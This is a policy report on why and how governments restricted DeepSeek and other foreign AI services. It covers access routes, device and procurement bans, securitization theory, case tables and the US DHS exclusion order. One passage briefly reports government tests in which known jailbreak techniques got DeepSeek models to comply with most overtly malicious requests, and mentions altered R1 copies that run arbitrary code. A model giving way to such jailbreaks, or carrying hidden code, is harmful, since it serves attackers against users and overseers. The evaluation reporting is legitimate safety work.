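# National security framing and the restriction of foreign AI services

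## What does it mean to treat an AI service as a national security risk?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company in Hangzhou that makes large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since January 2025, governments in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia have restricted its services. Most restrictions cover officials and their work devices, and a few apply to the general public. Many of these governments cited national security, fearing that the Chinese state could access whatever their officials typed. Governments had earlier used similar reasoning against Chinese telecom equipment, Russian antivirus software and the video app TikTok.

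Security framing presents a service as a threat to the state, rather than as a danger to its users or a breach of ordinary law. Officials called DeepSeek a security risk and restrictions followed, so the framing may have led to the restrictions. This is hard to check because "banning DeepSeek" can mean anything from deleting an app on a civil servant's phone to cutting the company off from American suppliers. It also matters how the service reached people.

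### How a model reaches its users

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with a model called R1, which it said matched a leading model from OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, at a fraction of the cost. Within days, its app had overtaken ChatGPT in the American iPhone store, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). An app is one of three ways to use such a model, and the user's words end up in a different place with each.

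When a person types a question into DeepSeek's app or website, the phone or browser sends it to DeepSeek's computers, which run the model and return an answer. The provider of a hosted service like this receives everything the user enters. DeepSeek's privacy policy (2026) states that the company will "directly collect, process and store" personal data in China, and that companies in its group may use the data to train models. Users who joined in the first rush had no such notice. The legal scholar Christakis points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the policy then in force did not say where the data went.

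Developers can use DeepSeek's programming interface (API) to send text to DeepSeek's computers and show the replies in their own products, so a customer chatting with a shop's help desk may be using DeepSeek without seeing its name. DeepSeek's terms for developers (2025) make the developer legally responsible for the customer's personal data and for telling the customer how the product handles it. Chinese law governs the contract, which does not specify where data is stored. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover these customers. An agency that has blocked the DeepSeek app can therefore still buy software that sends text to DeepSeek.

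DeepSeek also publishes open weights, the trained numerical parameters of its models, under a permissive licence. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and Christakis notes that the prompts then never go to China. Most people lack the hardware, but cloud companies have it. GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?* reported that Microsoft and Amazon were already offering R1 to their customers by early 2025. Those customers still use a hosted service, but the host is American and DeepSeek itself receives nothing.

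Running the model locally addresses concerns about where the data goes, but not about how the model behaves. Christakis cites tests in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, ran DeepSeek's weights itself and tried 17 well-known tricks for getting round a model's refusals. The DeepSeek models complied with 94 to 100% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models. Local copies can also be tampered with, and security researchers found altered versions of R1 online that could run arbitrary code when loaded. A government worried about Chinese servers would therefore have reason to restrict different routes of access from one worried about weak safeguards.

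### From device rules to trade blacklists

The mildest restriction, and the most common in the DeepSeek case, is a device rule, which bans installing or using a service on government devices and networks. On 4 February 2025, for example, Australia's federal government told its agencies to remove DeepSeek from all their systems. Any employer might make such a rule about its own equipment, but governments differ on what the rule covers. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* covers products that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly". In the United States, the University of Idaho, applying Energy Department requirements, extended its ban to open weights on department-owned devices, even though these can run without sending data to China.

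A procurement exclusion goes further, because it stops agencies from buying a product or anything that contains it. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the official notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). That wording includes products that use DeepSeek through its programming interface, which would otherwise fall outside the order. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the order does not apply to private computers or personal use.

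Removal from app stores is the first step that affects the public. In February 2025 DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean stores on the advice of the country's data-protection regulator, then restored it ten weeks later after making changes. Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to review whether to block the app in Germany, and Christakis reports that both companies declined. Even after an app is removed, people can still reach the service in other ways. When Italy's regulator looked into DeepSeek in January 2025, the app was already gone from Italian stores, but the website and existing accounts still worked.

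The next measure is a ban on hosting or use, which forbids the provider to serve the public or forbids other companies to run the model. Italy's regulator did this on 30 January 2025, when it prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. Open weights make such bans hard to enforce because others already have copies, as Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told GZERO Media in the first weeks after R1's release.

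Trade blacklisting restricts a company's suppliers. The main American instrument is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a news story based on unnamed sources, reported that as of June 2026 officials had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms they considered security risks. Blacklisting is the strongest step from the company's point of view, because it could lose access to chips and software, but it would not keep an American official's prompts out of China.

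| Step | App or website | Programming interface | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device rule | Closed on official devices | Closed only if the rule covers products built on the service | Closed only if the rule covers them |
| Procurement exclusion | Closed to agencies | Closed to agencies if the order covers third-party products | Same as for the programming interface |
| Removal from app stores | App closed to new users, website open | Open | Open |
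| Ban on hosting or use | Closed, if the provider obeys | Closed, if the provider obeys | Closed to law-abiding hosts, private copies remain |
| Trade blacklisting | Open | Open | Open |

### Securitization

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of security, a process they called securitization. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) summarise it in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a political actor claims that something threatens the survival of a thing worth protecting, usually the state, says the matter is urgent, and asks for measures that bypass the established rules. This attempt is called a "securitizing move". It succeeds if the audience, which might be a legislature, the voters or other officials, accepts it. Leaders may then, as an essay published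 by E-International Relations puts it, "break normal procedures and rules".

In February 2025 Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, two members of the House intelligence committee, introduced a bill to remove DeepSeek from federal devices, and Gottheimer called the app "a five-alarm national security fire". In this example, the two congressmen were the actors, the country and its citizens' data were what needed protecting, and Congress was the audience. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of January 2026. The Navy, the Pentagon's network agency and NASA had all restricted DeepSeek under their own authority before the two men introduced the bill, so those restrictions did not depend on Congress accepting Gottheimer's description.

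The theory concerns whether the audience accepts the claim, not whether it is true. Buzan and his co-authors treat the word "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying it does something, as making a promise or naming a ship does (E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their comparison). A service that a government has securitized may be a harmless chatbot or a tool for espionage. People do use "securitized" as an accusation, and the theory's founders thought it generally better to handle problems through normal politics. But they objected to what happens to debate once an issue leaves normal politics, and that objection is fair even when the threat is real.

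The theory fits a ban on a phone app imperfectly, because it describes emergencies and suspended rules, and a ministry that tells its staff to delete some software has suspended no rules. Later scholars widened the theory to include routine bureaucratic practice, where nobody declares an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a related distinction from Rhinard and colleagues, between threat-based securitization, which justifies exceptional measures by naming an enemy, and risk-based securitization, which justifies precautions, such as safety margins, by describing conditions that could lead to harm. In normal politics, officials instead weigh the issue against other goods and compromise.

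They applied the distinction to 25 American texts about AI from government, technical organisations and the press. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times. Passages about militarization made up 10.67% of the material they coded in that report, and passages about regulation 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The sample is small, the researchers chose it themselves, and it measures how officials talk rather than what they restrict. The analysis is still useful for interpreting the DeepSeek rules. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4*, for instance, uses the language of precaution even when it refers to a foreign state. It directs agencies to manage the risks of DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and of that data's exposure to a foreign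 government's orders.

The theory also doesn't fully answer what gets a service restricted. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, the theory is meant to explain how a particular policy becomes possible. A government may still decline to adopt a policy that has become possible.

### Ground, power and motive

Arguments about these restrictions often mix up the reason officials give, the law they use and what they actually want. These are fairly easy to separate in the DHS order. The stated reason was security risk, and the legal basis was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which allows orders excluding products from federal systems. The dispute is over motive. The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) records the objection by China's foreign ministry that Washington was politicizing technology and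 trade in the name of national security. Both governments could be right, because a government may want to hold back a competitor and also have a sound reason to keep its documents off that competitor's servers.

A regulator can act in good faith and still use a legal power that doesn't fit its reason for acting. Berlin's data-protection commissioner objected that DeepSeek was transferring Germans' personal data to China, and relied on European rules about data exports. Christakis considers the concern legitimate but thinks the commissioner probably relied on the wrong rules. He argues that they apply when a company in Europe sends data abroad, whereas DeepSeek collects data directly from users, which other parts of the same law cover.

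The stated ground of national security is most strained in an American case. In 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, by the law firm Polsinelli, describes this as a response to a months-long dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on how the Defense Department could use Claude. The government used the vocabulary of foreign infiltration in a dispute about contract terms. A government's stated grounds and legal powers are usually documented, but its motive has to be inferred from timing and comparison with other cases, so conclusions about motive deserve less confidence.

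### Three tests of whether the framing decides

Some governments have restricted AI services without making a security claim, which suggests that the framing is not necessary. The clearest examples are from Italy, where the data-protection regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and banned DeepSeek in 2025, both times on privacy grounds. Canada's government cited "serious privacy concerns" when it restricted DeepSeek on official phones, and its rule was much the same as the one in Australia's security direction. Other cases are harder to classify. In January 2025, India's finance ministry told staff to avoid AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office computers because they endangered the confidentiality of government documents. Whether that is a security claim depends on how broadly "security" is defined, and a broad enough definition would make every restriction a security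 measure.

It is hard to check whether calling an AI service a national security risk is sufficient to get it restricted. Governments announce bans but seldom announce decisions to leave something alone, so any collection of cases will overrepresent those where the claim led to a restriction. Some failures are still visible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that whatever people typed into DeepSeek would go to China and fall under Chinese law, and then described using it as a "personal choice" for the public. Whether the claim is sufficient probably also depends on the step being considered. A claim that is enough for a device rule, which a ministry can issue with almost no difficulty, was not enough by June 2026 to put DeepSeek on the Entity List.

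Evidence on whether governments treat the same conduct by domestic or allied services in the same way is easy to find but also easy to misread. The Western Australian government specified that its position on DeepSeek "does not extend to the use of other AI products" (WA Government, 2025). The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists how federal officials have used one power. They ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek and products from the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and restricted TikTok. When the problem was in network equipment from Cisco, an American company, they ordered agencies to install updates and look for signs of compromise.

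An update can repair a flaw in Cisco's software but can't change which government can give DeepSeek orders, which helps explain the apparent double standard. The US has also used its FASCSA power against a company that isn't Chinese. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes an order excluding Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm, from the purchases of US intelligence agencies. A proper comparison has to hold the conduct fixed, for example by looking at a third country such as India or Italy, where ChatGPT and DeepSeek are both foreign and both send citizens' words abroad.

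The closest comparison is in Italy, where the regulator banned both OpenAI's and DeepSeek's services. OpenAI cooperated and its ban ended within weeks, though a €15 million fine followed in December 2024. DeepSeek answered the regulator's questions by saying that European law did not apply to it. The regulator banned its service two days after asking, and the ban was still in force a year later. The companies' answers explain this difference at least as well as their nationality does, though Christakis and Raj add that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees at the time and a far smaller legal staff than OpenAI.

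## Which foreign AI services have governments restricted, and on what grounds?

Most restrictions on DeepSeek date from a few weeks in early 2025. The US Navy emailed sailors about the app on 24 January, and Italy banned the service on 30 January. By mid-February, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, several South Korean ministries and at least four American states had acted too. The Czech government followed in July. In January 2026, Texas extended its restrictions to many other Chinese AI developers. Later that year, the Homeland Security order covered US civilian agencies because, according to Reuters' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), officials using DeepSeek might send sensitive data to China.

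The main cases fall under four grounds: privacy, a threat from a foreign state, ordinary workplace IT risk, and state control of what AI services may tell the public. Most of the case statuses below come from Christakis and Raj's survey, which runs to the end of January 2026.

| Ground | Authority and date | Scope | Evidence cited | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Italy, data-protection authority, 30 Jan 2025 | Processing of Italian users' data | English-only privacy policy, unclear legal basis, storage in China | In force, Jan 2026 |
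| Privacy | South Korea, privacy regulator, 15 Feb 2025 | New downloads by the public | Transfer of prompts to a ByteDance company without consent | Downloads back on 28 Apr 2025, case closed Nov 2025 |
| Privacy | Germany, Berlin commissioner, 27 June 2025 | Request to Apple and Google to review the app | Storage in China without equivalent protection | App still in stores, Jan 2026 |
| Privacy | Canada, Treasury Board, 7 Feb 2025 | Federal mobile devices | Collection and retention of sensitive personal data | No reversal by Jan 2026 |
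| Foreign state | Australia, Home Affairs, 4 Feb 2025 | Federal systems and devices | Intelligence advice, exposure of data to a foreign government's orders | Still listed, Aug 2026 |
| Foreign state | Taiwan, digital ministry, 31 Jan 2025 | Public agencies and critical infrastructure | Transfer of data across the border | No reversal by Jan 2026 |
| Foreign state | South Korea, four ministries, early 2025 | Ministry networks | Intelligence service's report on data collection | No reversal by Jan 2026 |
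| Foreign state | Czech Republic, 9 July 2025 | Ministries, operators of critical systems | Chinese law, past hacking, flaws in the app | Broader warning on China followed |
| Foreign state | NASA, 31 Jan 2025 | Staff and agency networks | Servers outside the United States | Homeland Security order now applies |
| Foreign state | Texas, 31 Jan 2025 | State devices, personal devices used for work | Affiliation with the Chinese state | List extended, Jan 2026 |
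| Foreign state | New York, Feb 2025 | State-managed devices and networks | Links to foreign surveillance and censorship | No reversal by Jan 2026 |
| Foreign state | Virginia, 11 Feb 2025 | State devices and networks, public universities | Code able to send logins to China Mobile | No reversal by Jan 2026 |
| Workplace IT | US Navy, 24 Jan 2025 | Sailors | 2023 memo on public AI tools | Navy denied any specific ban |
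| Workplace IT | US House, 30 Jan 2025 | Congressional staff | Criminals using DeepSeek to spread malware | No reversal by Jan 2026 |
| Workplace IT | India, finance ministry, 29 Jan 2025 | Office computers, for ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek | Risk to confidential documents | No reversal by Jan 2026 |
| Workplace IT | US House, Mar 2024 | Microsoft Copilot on staff devices | Leaks to unapproved cloud services | Copilot readmitted, Sept 2025 |
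| Content control | China, Aug 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | None needed, approval comes first | In force |

### The case that DeepSeek serves a foreign state

The Czech cyber-security agency, NÚKIB, made the most detailed public argument. Its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) rated the threat as "High", and operators of critical systems had to adopt that rating in their own risk assessments. On the same day, the cabinet passed a resolution binding the ministries (NÚKIB, 2025).

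The agency first cited Chinese law. A 2017 statute requires every Chinese organisation to support intelligence work and keep it secret. Rules from 2021 require technology companies to report security flaws within two days to the industry ministry, which passes them to the Ministry of State Security. The agency then cited APT31, a hacking group that Czech intelligence bodies link to the same security ministry and that had been attacking a Czech foreign ministry network since 2022. The agency concluded that China was "highly likely" to use DeepSeek's products for intelligence. It based this prediction on the law and the conduct of other Chinese actors, rather than on a known case of officials in Beijing reading DeepSeek prompts. It also drew on classified information, so outsiders can't assess the whole case.

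Its evidence of DeepSeek's own ties to the state is weaker. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium hosted by Premier Li Qiang, and the parent company, a hedge fund, holds an official high-technology designation. Many successful Chinese technology firms probably have similar ties.

The technical findings are more specific to DeepSeek. The iPhone app sent some data unencrypted, used an outdated cipher and stored encryption keys in its code, where an attacker could extract them. Days after R1's release, security analysts also found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. Virginia's order cited research that the app contained code able to send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the US bars from its telecom market. Plenty of apps from other countries have had faults like these, and a government that objected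 only to the faults could have asked the company to repair them. Governor Glenn Youngkin's stated aim was wider. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (2025) quotes him on safeguarding the state's information from the Chinese Communist Party.

At least one piece of evidence cited for restricting DeepSeek later proved weak. The company's privacy policy of December 2024 said that it collected users' "keystroke patterns or rhythms", which could help identify a person from how they type. South Korea's intelligence service repeated this on 9 February 2025, and Oregon relied on it when it blocked the app three days later. DeepSeek removed the line from its policy that month. It told South Korea's privacy regulator that it had drafted the clause before deciding what to collect, and that it had never gathered such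 data. This is the company's own account, which the regulator recorded without reporting any contrary finding. Oregon's memo also cited the storage of data in China, which has not changed.

NÚKIB also argued that the range of governments acting against DeepSeek, ten countries and territories by April 2025, showed an objective risk rather than a shared culture. But its list included Italy, which had acted on privacy grounds, and India, whose circular named ChatGPT alongside DeepSeek. And governments that share intelligence and read one another's warnings do not reach their judgments independently. The count shows that concern was widespread, but it is weaker evidence about whether the Chinese state was using the app.

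Texas based its restrictions on companies' links to China. The first ban, announced in Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025), covered DeepSeek, the social apps RedNote and Lemon8, and three stock-trading apps. It applied to contractors as well as employees, and to personal devices used for work. Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) added the AI developers Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan, among others, as well as the battery maker CATL, the television makers TCL and Hisense, and the clothing retailer Shein. The governor said that Texas Cyber Command, a state agency set up in 2025, had carried out a threat assessment, but the announcement gives no findings about any single product. Alabama's rule also covers Chinese-affiliated AI platforms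 in general, not only DeepSeek, according to Yellowhammer News' *Governor Ivey orders ban on Chinese-affiliated AI platforms from state IT systems*.

Australia's direction against DeepSeek was part of a broader scheme. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reports that Stephanie Foster, the secretary of Home Affairs, found an "unacceptable level of security risk" on the advice of intelligence agencies. The Australian Department of Home Affairs lists an instruction from seven months earlier that told agencies to look for foreign ownership, control or influence in all the technology they bought. In October 2025 the department added a standing "Deny List" for products that pose a risk of foreign interference, espionage or sabotage, Cyber Daily reported. These rules cover influence from any foreign country and need not name China, but the department's bans and restrictions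 have so far fallen on Chinese and Russian companies.

American federal agencies gave much shorter justifications. CNBC's *NASA becomes latest federal agency to block China’s DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a memo saying that DeepSeek's servers "operate outside of the United States", which is also true of many other services. Staff in several Commerce Department bureaus received a mass email saying only that the ban would help keep the department's systems safe, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. New York's directive gave a fuller reason, referring to "foreign government surveillance and censorship", according to Tech.co's *NY State First To Ban DeepSeek From Government Devices*. NÚKIB also described how DeepSeek's chatbot avoids subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings, but explicitly said this was not part of the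 justification for its warning.

These governments also treated open weights differently. NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open models if an organisation runs them locally with no connection to the company's servers. The University of Idaho's ban includes them, although *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* (Ewart and Nomura, 2025) describes the federal guidance behind the ban as aimed at platforms that "may pose data risks". The Czech rule follows more closely from the worry about Chinese servers, while the Idaho rule makes more sense if the worry extends to the model itself or to the university's standing with its federal funder.

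### Privacy orders reached the public

The foreign-state restrictions bind officials and contractors, except for the Czech duty on operators of critical systems. Some private companies copied them voluntarily. The Australian telecoms Telstra, Optus and TPG barred DeepSeek from work devices after the federal direction, and Toyota and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries did the same in Japan. In Italy and South Korea, privacy regulators imposed the measures that affected ordinary users.

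Italy's regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, whether it trained its models on that data, and whether it stored the data in China. The Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" (*Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). It also objected that the privacy policy was available only in English and that storing data in China breached European rules on the security of processing. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* describes the DeepSeek order as definitive, whereas Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT was a temporary limitation. Its definitive form therefore set no date for review, although the regulator opened an investigation at the same time.

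Data-protection authorities or consumer groups in a dozen other European countries took up the matter of DeepSeek. Christakis and Raj record no other ban by a European regulator by the end of January 2026. Luxembourg's regulator advised people not to install DeepSeek's files and never to type confidential information into the website, and Poland's recommended "extreme caution". Like Britain's warning, these left the decision to users.

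DeepSeek's app became unavailable in South Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February 2025, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025), but people who already had it could keep using it. A regulatory official quoted by Asia Business Daily later stressed that the regulator had not ordered the suspension. The regulator had found that DeepSeek sent users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine, a ByteDance group company, without asking for consent or disclosing it.

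Four South Korean ministries had meanwhile blocked DeepSeek on their own networks. South Korea therefore had a privacy case and a security case against DeepSeek at the same time, partly over the same data flows.

### Rules that also caught American products

News reports widely counted the US Navy as the first American body to ban DeepSeek, and Christakis and Raj do too. The Navy's email of 24 January 2025 told sailors not to use the app "in any capacity" because of concerns about its origin and use. But a Navy spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2025) that people had misread the email, which was a reminder of a September 2023 memo on generative AI and used DeepSeek as the latest example. That memo warned that such systems keep every prompt, and it restricted any public AI tool, wherever its maker was based. The restriction therefore predated the email's concern about DeepSeek's origin.

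The US House of Representatives has restricted both American and Chinese AI products, which allows the closest comparison of the two under one authority. In June 2023 it banned the free version of ChatGPT for congressional staff and allowed limited use of the paid one. In March 2024 it barred Microsoft Copilot because the assistant might leak House data to unapproved cloud services, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). In a January 2025 notice, it called DeepSeek "currently unauthorized for official House use" and warned that criminals were already using the app to infect devices. The House treated DeepSeek much as it had treated Copilot, as unapproved software.

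In September 2025 the House readmitted Copilot with "heightened legal and data protections", according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). Technical staff had been testing it since June, and the House made up to 6,000 licences available for a year. The House has not readmitted DeepSeek. One explanation is favouritism towards an American supplier. Another is that Microsoft could sell the House a version whose contract and servers the House could check, while any promise from DeepSeek would still be subject to Chinese intelligence law. Both may be true, and the House record doesn't show how much each contributed.

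Agencies elsewhere placed similar restrictions on other American products. Australia's Department of Home Affairs, which later issued the DeepSeek direction, suspended its staff's use of ChatGPT in 2023. In June 2025 the US Coast Guard stopped its members from using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for work because of a new Homeland Security policy. *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) lists three government-run chatbots that members could use instead. Governments that blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, did so because of harm to private people rather than to keep official documents secret.

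In India, the finance ministry's circular treated ChatGPT and DeepSeek alike, and the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that Indian servers could host DeepSeek's open model after security checks. The official position depended on where the data went. Two lawyers asked the Delhi High Court to ban DeepSeek completely, arguing that it threatened India's sovereignty. In October 2025 the judges asked the government how it meant to deal with the risks, but they had not ordered a ban by January 2026.

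Some governments treated the two countries' products differently. In 2025, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions allowed some use of large language models on its devices but explicitly banned DeepSeek. A general worry about typing official information into chatbots can't explain the ban, because that worry would apply to the permitted models too.

### China's approval rule

China controls access more tightly than any of the governments that restricted DeepSeek. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers of services offered to the public that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. The measures also forbid output that endangers national security or undermines the political system. They apply to both Chinese and foreign providers, and the internet regulator can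 have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. The measures don't cover tools that a company uses only internally.

China's licensing rule for chatbots applies security framing to a whole category of product, without naming a country or requiring evidence of a fault. DeepSeek has to satisfy it too. The rule's effect on American services is hard to measure. OpenAI had already left China off the list of places where it offered ChatGPT, so the rule did not cause ChatGPT's absence, but an American chatbot that wanted to enter would have to censor its answers on Chinese politics. Beijing's complaint that Washington politicizes technology is therefore awkward, because Beijing itself licenses chatbots partly on political grounds, though this does not settle whether the American order was justified.

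### Can a provider comply its way out?

South Korea's privacy case is the clearest example of a provider doing so. After the regulator's inquiry of 31 January 2025, DeepSeek admitted that it had not considered Korean law when it launched worldwide. It appointed a local representative in February, gave users a way to keep their prompts out of training in March, and submitted a privacy policy in Korean. On 10 April it stopped sending new prompts to Volcano Engine. The regulator published its findings on 24 April, and downloads resumed four days later. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company had accepted the regulator's recommendations only in part at that point. The recommendations included deleting the data it had already transferred. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

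In a smaller case, Greece's regulator ordered DeepSeek on 21 May 2025 to appoint a representative in the European Union, as European law requires of foreign companies that serve people there. DeepSeek told the regulator on 28 May that it had appointed a firm in Vienna, and the regulator closed that inquiry the next day. Each time, the regulator asked for something that a Chinese company could do. In Italy, where DeepSeek had disputed the regulator's authority, the ban stayed in place after the company added European terms to its privacy policy.

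Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons why DeepSeek cooperated more readily with the Korean regulator than with European ones. The Korean regulator had a record of severe penalties, including ordering a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law gave it more power over a local representative. And the Korean market may have mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European one. The third reason is a guess about the company's priorities. Alternatively, DeepSeek may simply have had a small legal team that could deal with only a few regulators at a time.

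Christakis and Raj record no government that lifted a security restriction because DeepSeek had changed something. The Korean settlement required disclosure, a legal basis for sending data abroad and an end to some transfers, but it let DeepSeek keep storing users' data in China. That satisfied the privacy regulator but did not address the Chinese laws on which the security case rests. Fixing every flaw in the app would not remove this concern, because DeepSeek would still be a Chinese company subject to those laws. The remaining options depend on others running the open model, such as a Czech agency using its own isolated computers or an Indian company hosting it in India.

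An order's legal basis doesn't always show whether a company can comply with it. Berlin's commissioner acted against DeepSeek under data-protection law, but the objections were that Chinese authorities have extensive access to personal data and that the EU has not recognised China's protections as adequate. DeepSeek can't change either by rewriting its privacy policy. In May 2025 the commissioner had asked the company to withdraw its apps voluntarily, stop the data transfers to China or bring them into line with European law. It did none of these, so the commissioner turned to Apple and Google.

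## Why is it easier to restrict a service on security grounds than on safety grounds?

American officials who call a service a security threat can cut it off from federal agencies first and defend the decision afterwards, while keeping part of the evidence secret. A regulator or parent who believes a service has harmed its users usually has to prove the harm before the service faces any consequences. The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek is a useful example of the security procedure because the department eventually published the text.

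### The DeepSeek order, step by step

Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) in December 2018, prompted by the case of Kaspersky's antivirus software. The Act set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a committee of officials from the White House budget office, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments. The council later issued a rule on how it shares information about risky suppliers and recommends action against them (Federal Acquisition Security Council, 2021). It takes referrals from inside and outside government and reviews public and non-public information, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

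The council can only recommend an order. The secretary of homeland security issues orders for civilian agencies, the defense secretary for the military, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The company receives notice of the recommendation and has 30 days to respond. Under the regulation as printed by FindLaw, the deciding official must consider that response along with the council's material.

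In DeepSeek's case the official was Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary. Bot Mutiny describes his Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, dated 24 July 2026. Its ban on purchases took effect at once and covered approved-product lists and online marketplaces. Agencies also had to "immediately" remove what they already had, including other firms' products built on DeepSeek, or seek an exception.

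An agency had 60 days to ask for an exception in writing. It needed a "compelling justification", such as damage to a critical function, and had to describe any alternative precautions. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, decides these requests. Only agencies can use this procedure, so it doesn't help DeepSeek or firms that sell software built on it. Until the removal was complete, the department encouraged but didn't require agencies to monitor their traffic and watch for data leaving their networks.

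The public learned of the July order in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). The department filed the notice 87 days after the listed release date (EconoTimes, 2026, *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date*), and it appeared the next day in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The department did not specify when the 60 days began. If they ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication.

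The order leaves out national security systems and those that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The Pentagon and the intelligence director have their own powers over such systems, and Congress had already passed a law in December 2025 aimed at the use of DeepSeek on them.

Restrictions will probably be hardest to enforce on third-party products, because software sellers need not advertise which model they use. Udinmwen describes tracking these products as a major challenge. Much of this work falls on federal contractors. PilieroMazza explains that a standard contract clause forbids them to supply anything an order covers, or to use it on the contract, and requires them to check a government website for new orders. The National Law Review complained in 2025 that regulators had not explained what counts as "use" under this clause. It is unclear, for example, whether a contractor breaks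 the rule if one of its programmers asks DeepSeek to tidy some code for a federal project.

### The evidence behind the order

The department listed these risks:

- DeepSeek and its servers are in China, where the law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services wide access to private companies' systems.
- Anyone who opens an account hands over personal information, and the company may also track users and "digitally fingerprint" them.
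- Prompts from federal employees or vendors may carry sensitive data to China, which could yield "actionable intelligence".
- The models may contain malware or other security flaws.
- Outside researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app.

The footnotes cite public sources, including DeepSeek's privacy policy, a report by a House select committee and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security firm NowSecure. Only the last item on the list describes a fault that somebody found, while the others describe what could happen. That fault is in the app and doesn't affect an American company's software that runs the open model on American servers, though the order appears to cover that software too. Mullin also reviewed the council's "affiliated evidence", which isn't public and may be stronger.

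FASCSA limits orders like this one. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, officials may not exclude a company "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership". The department therefore had to cite more than DeepSeek's foreign ownership, and it cited data collection, Chinese law and the app's flaws. The first two would apply to nearly any chatbot that a Chinese company hosts in China, so the limit probably does little to protect such companies.

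The department still disclosed much more about DeepSeek than the government did in the first FASCSA order, which the director of national intelligence issued against Acronis, the Swiss cybersecurity firm. That order, which has no end date, took effect on 11 July 2025, and officials posted it on a contracting website in mid-September (Mayer Brown (2025) gives the 15th, while Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) gives the 18th). Crowell's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces the entry, which refers for its grounds to a document that officials sent to Acronis, so nobody outside the government and the company can judge the evidence.

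An order may also have effects beyond federal purchasing. The Federal Communications Commission keeps a list of communications equipment and services that it considers security risks, and by law it must add any that the council has specifically determined to be a risk. Mayer Brown thinks the commission will probably treat a council recommendation as such a determination. It is unclear, though, whether a chatbot counts as a communications service.

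A company can challenge an order only in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, and must do so within 60 days of being notified. Under the US Code, the judges can strike the order down if officials acted arbitrarily, violated the constitution or the statute, skipped a required procedure, or lacked "substantial support" in the record. The judges may read classified evidence that the company may not see. Officials must review each order at least once a year and can rescind it.

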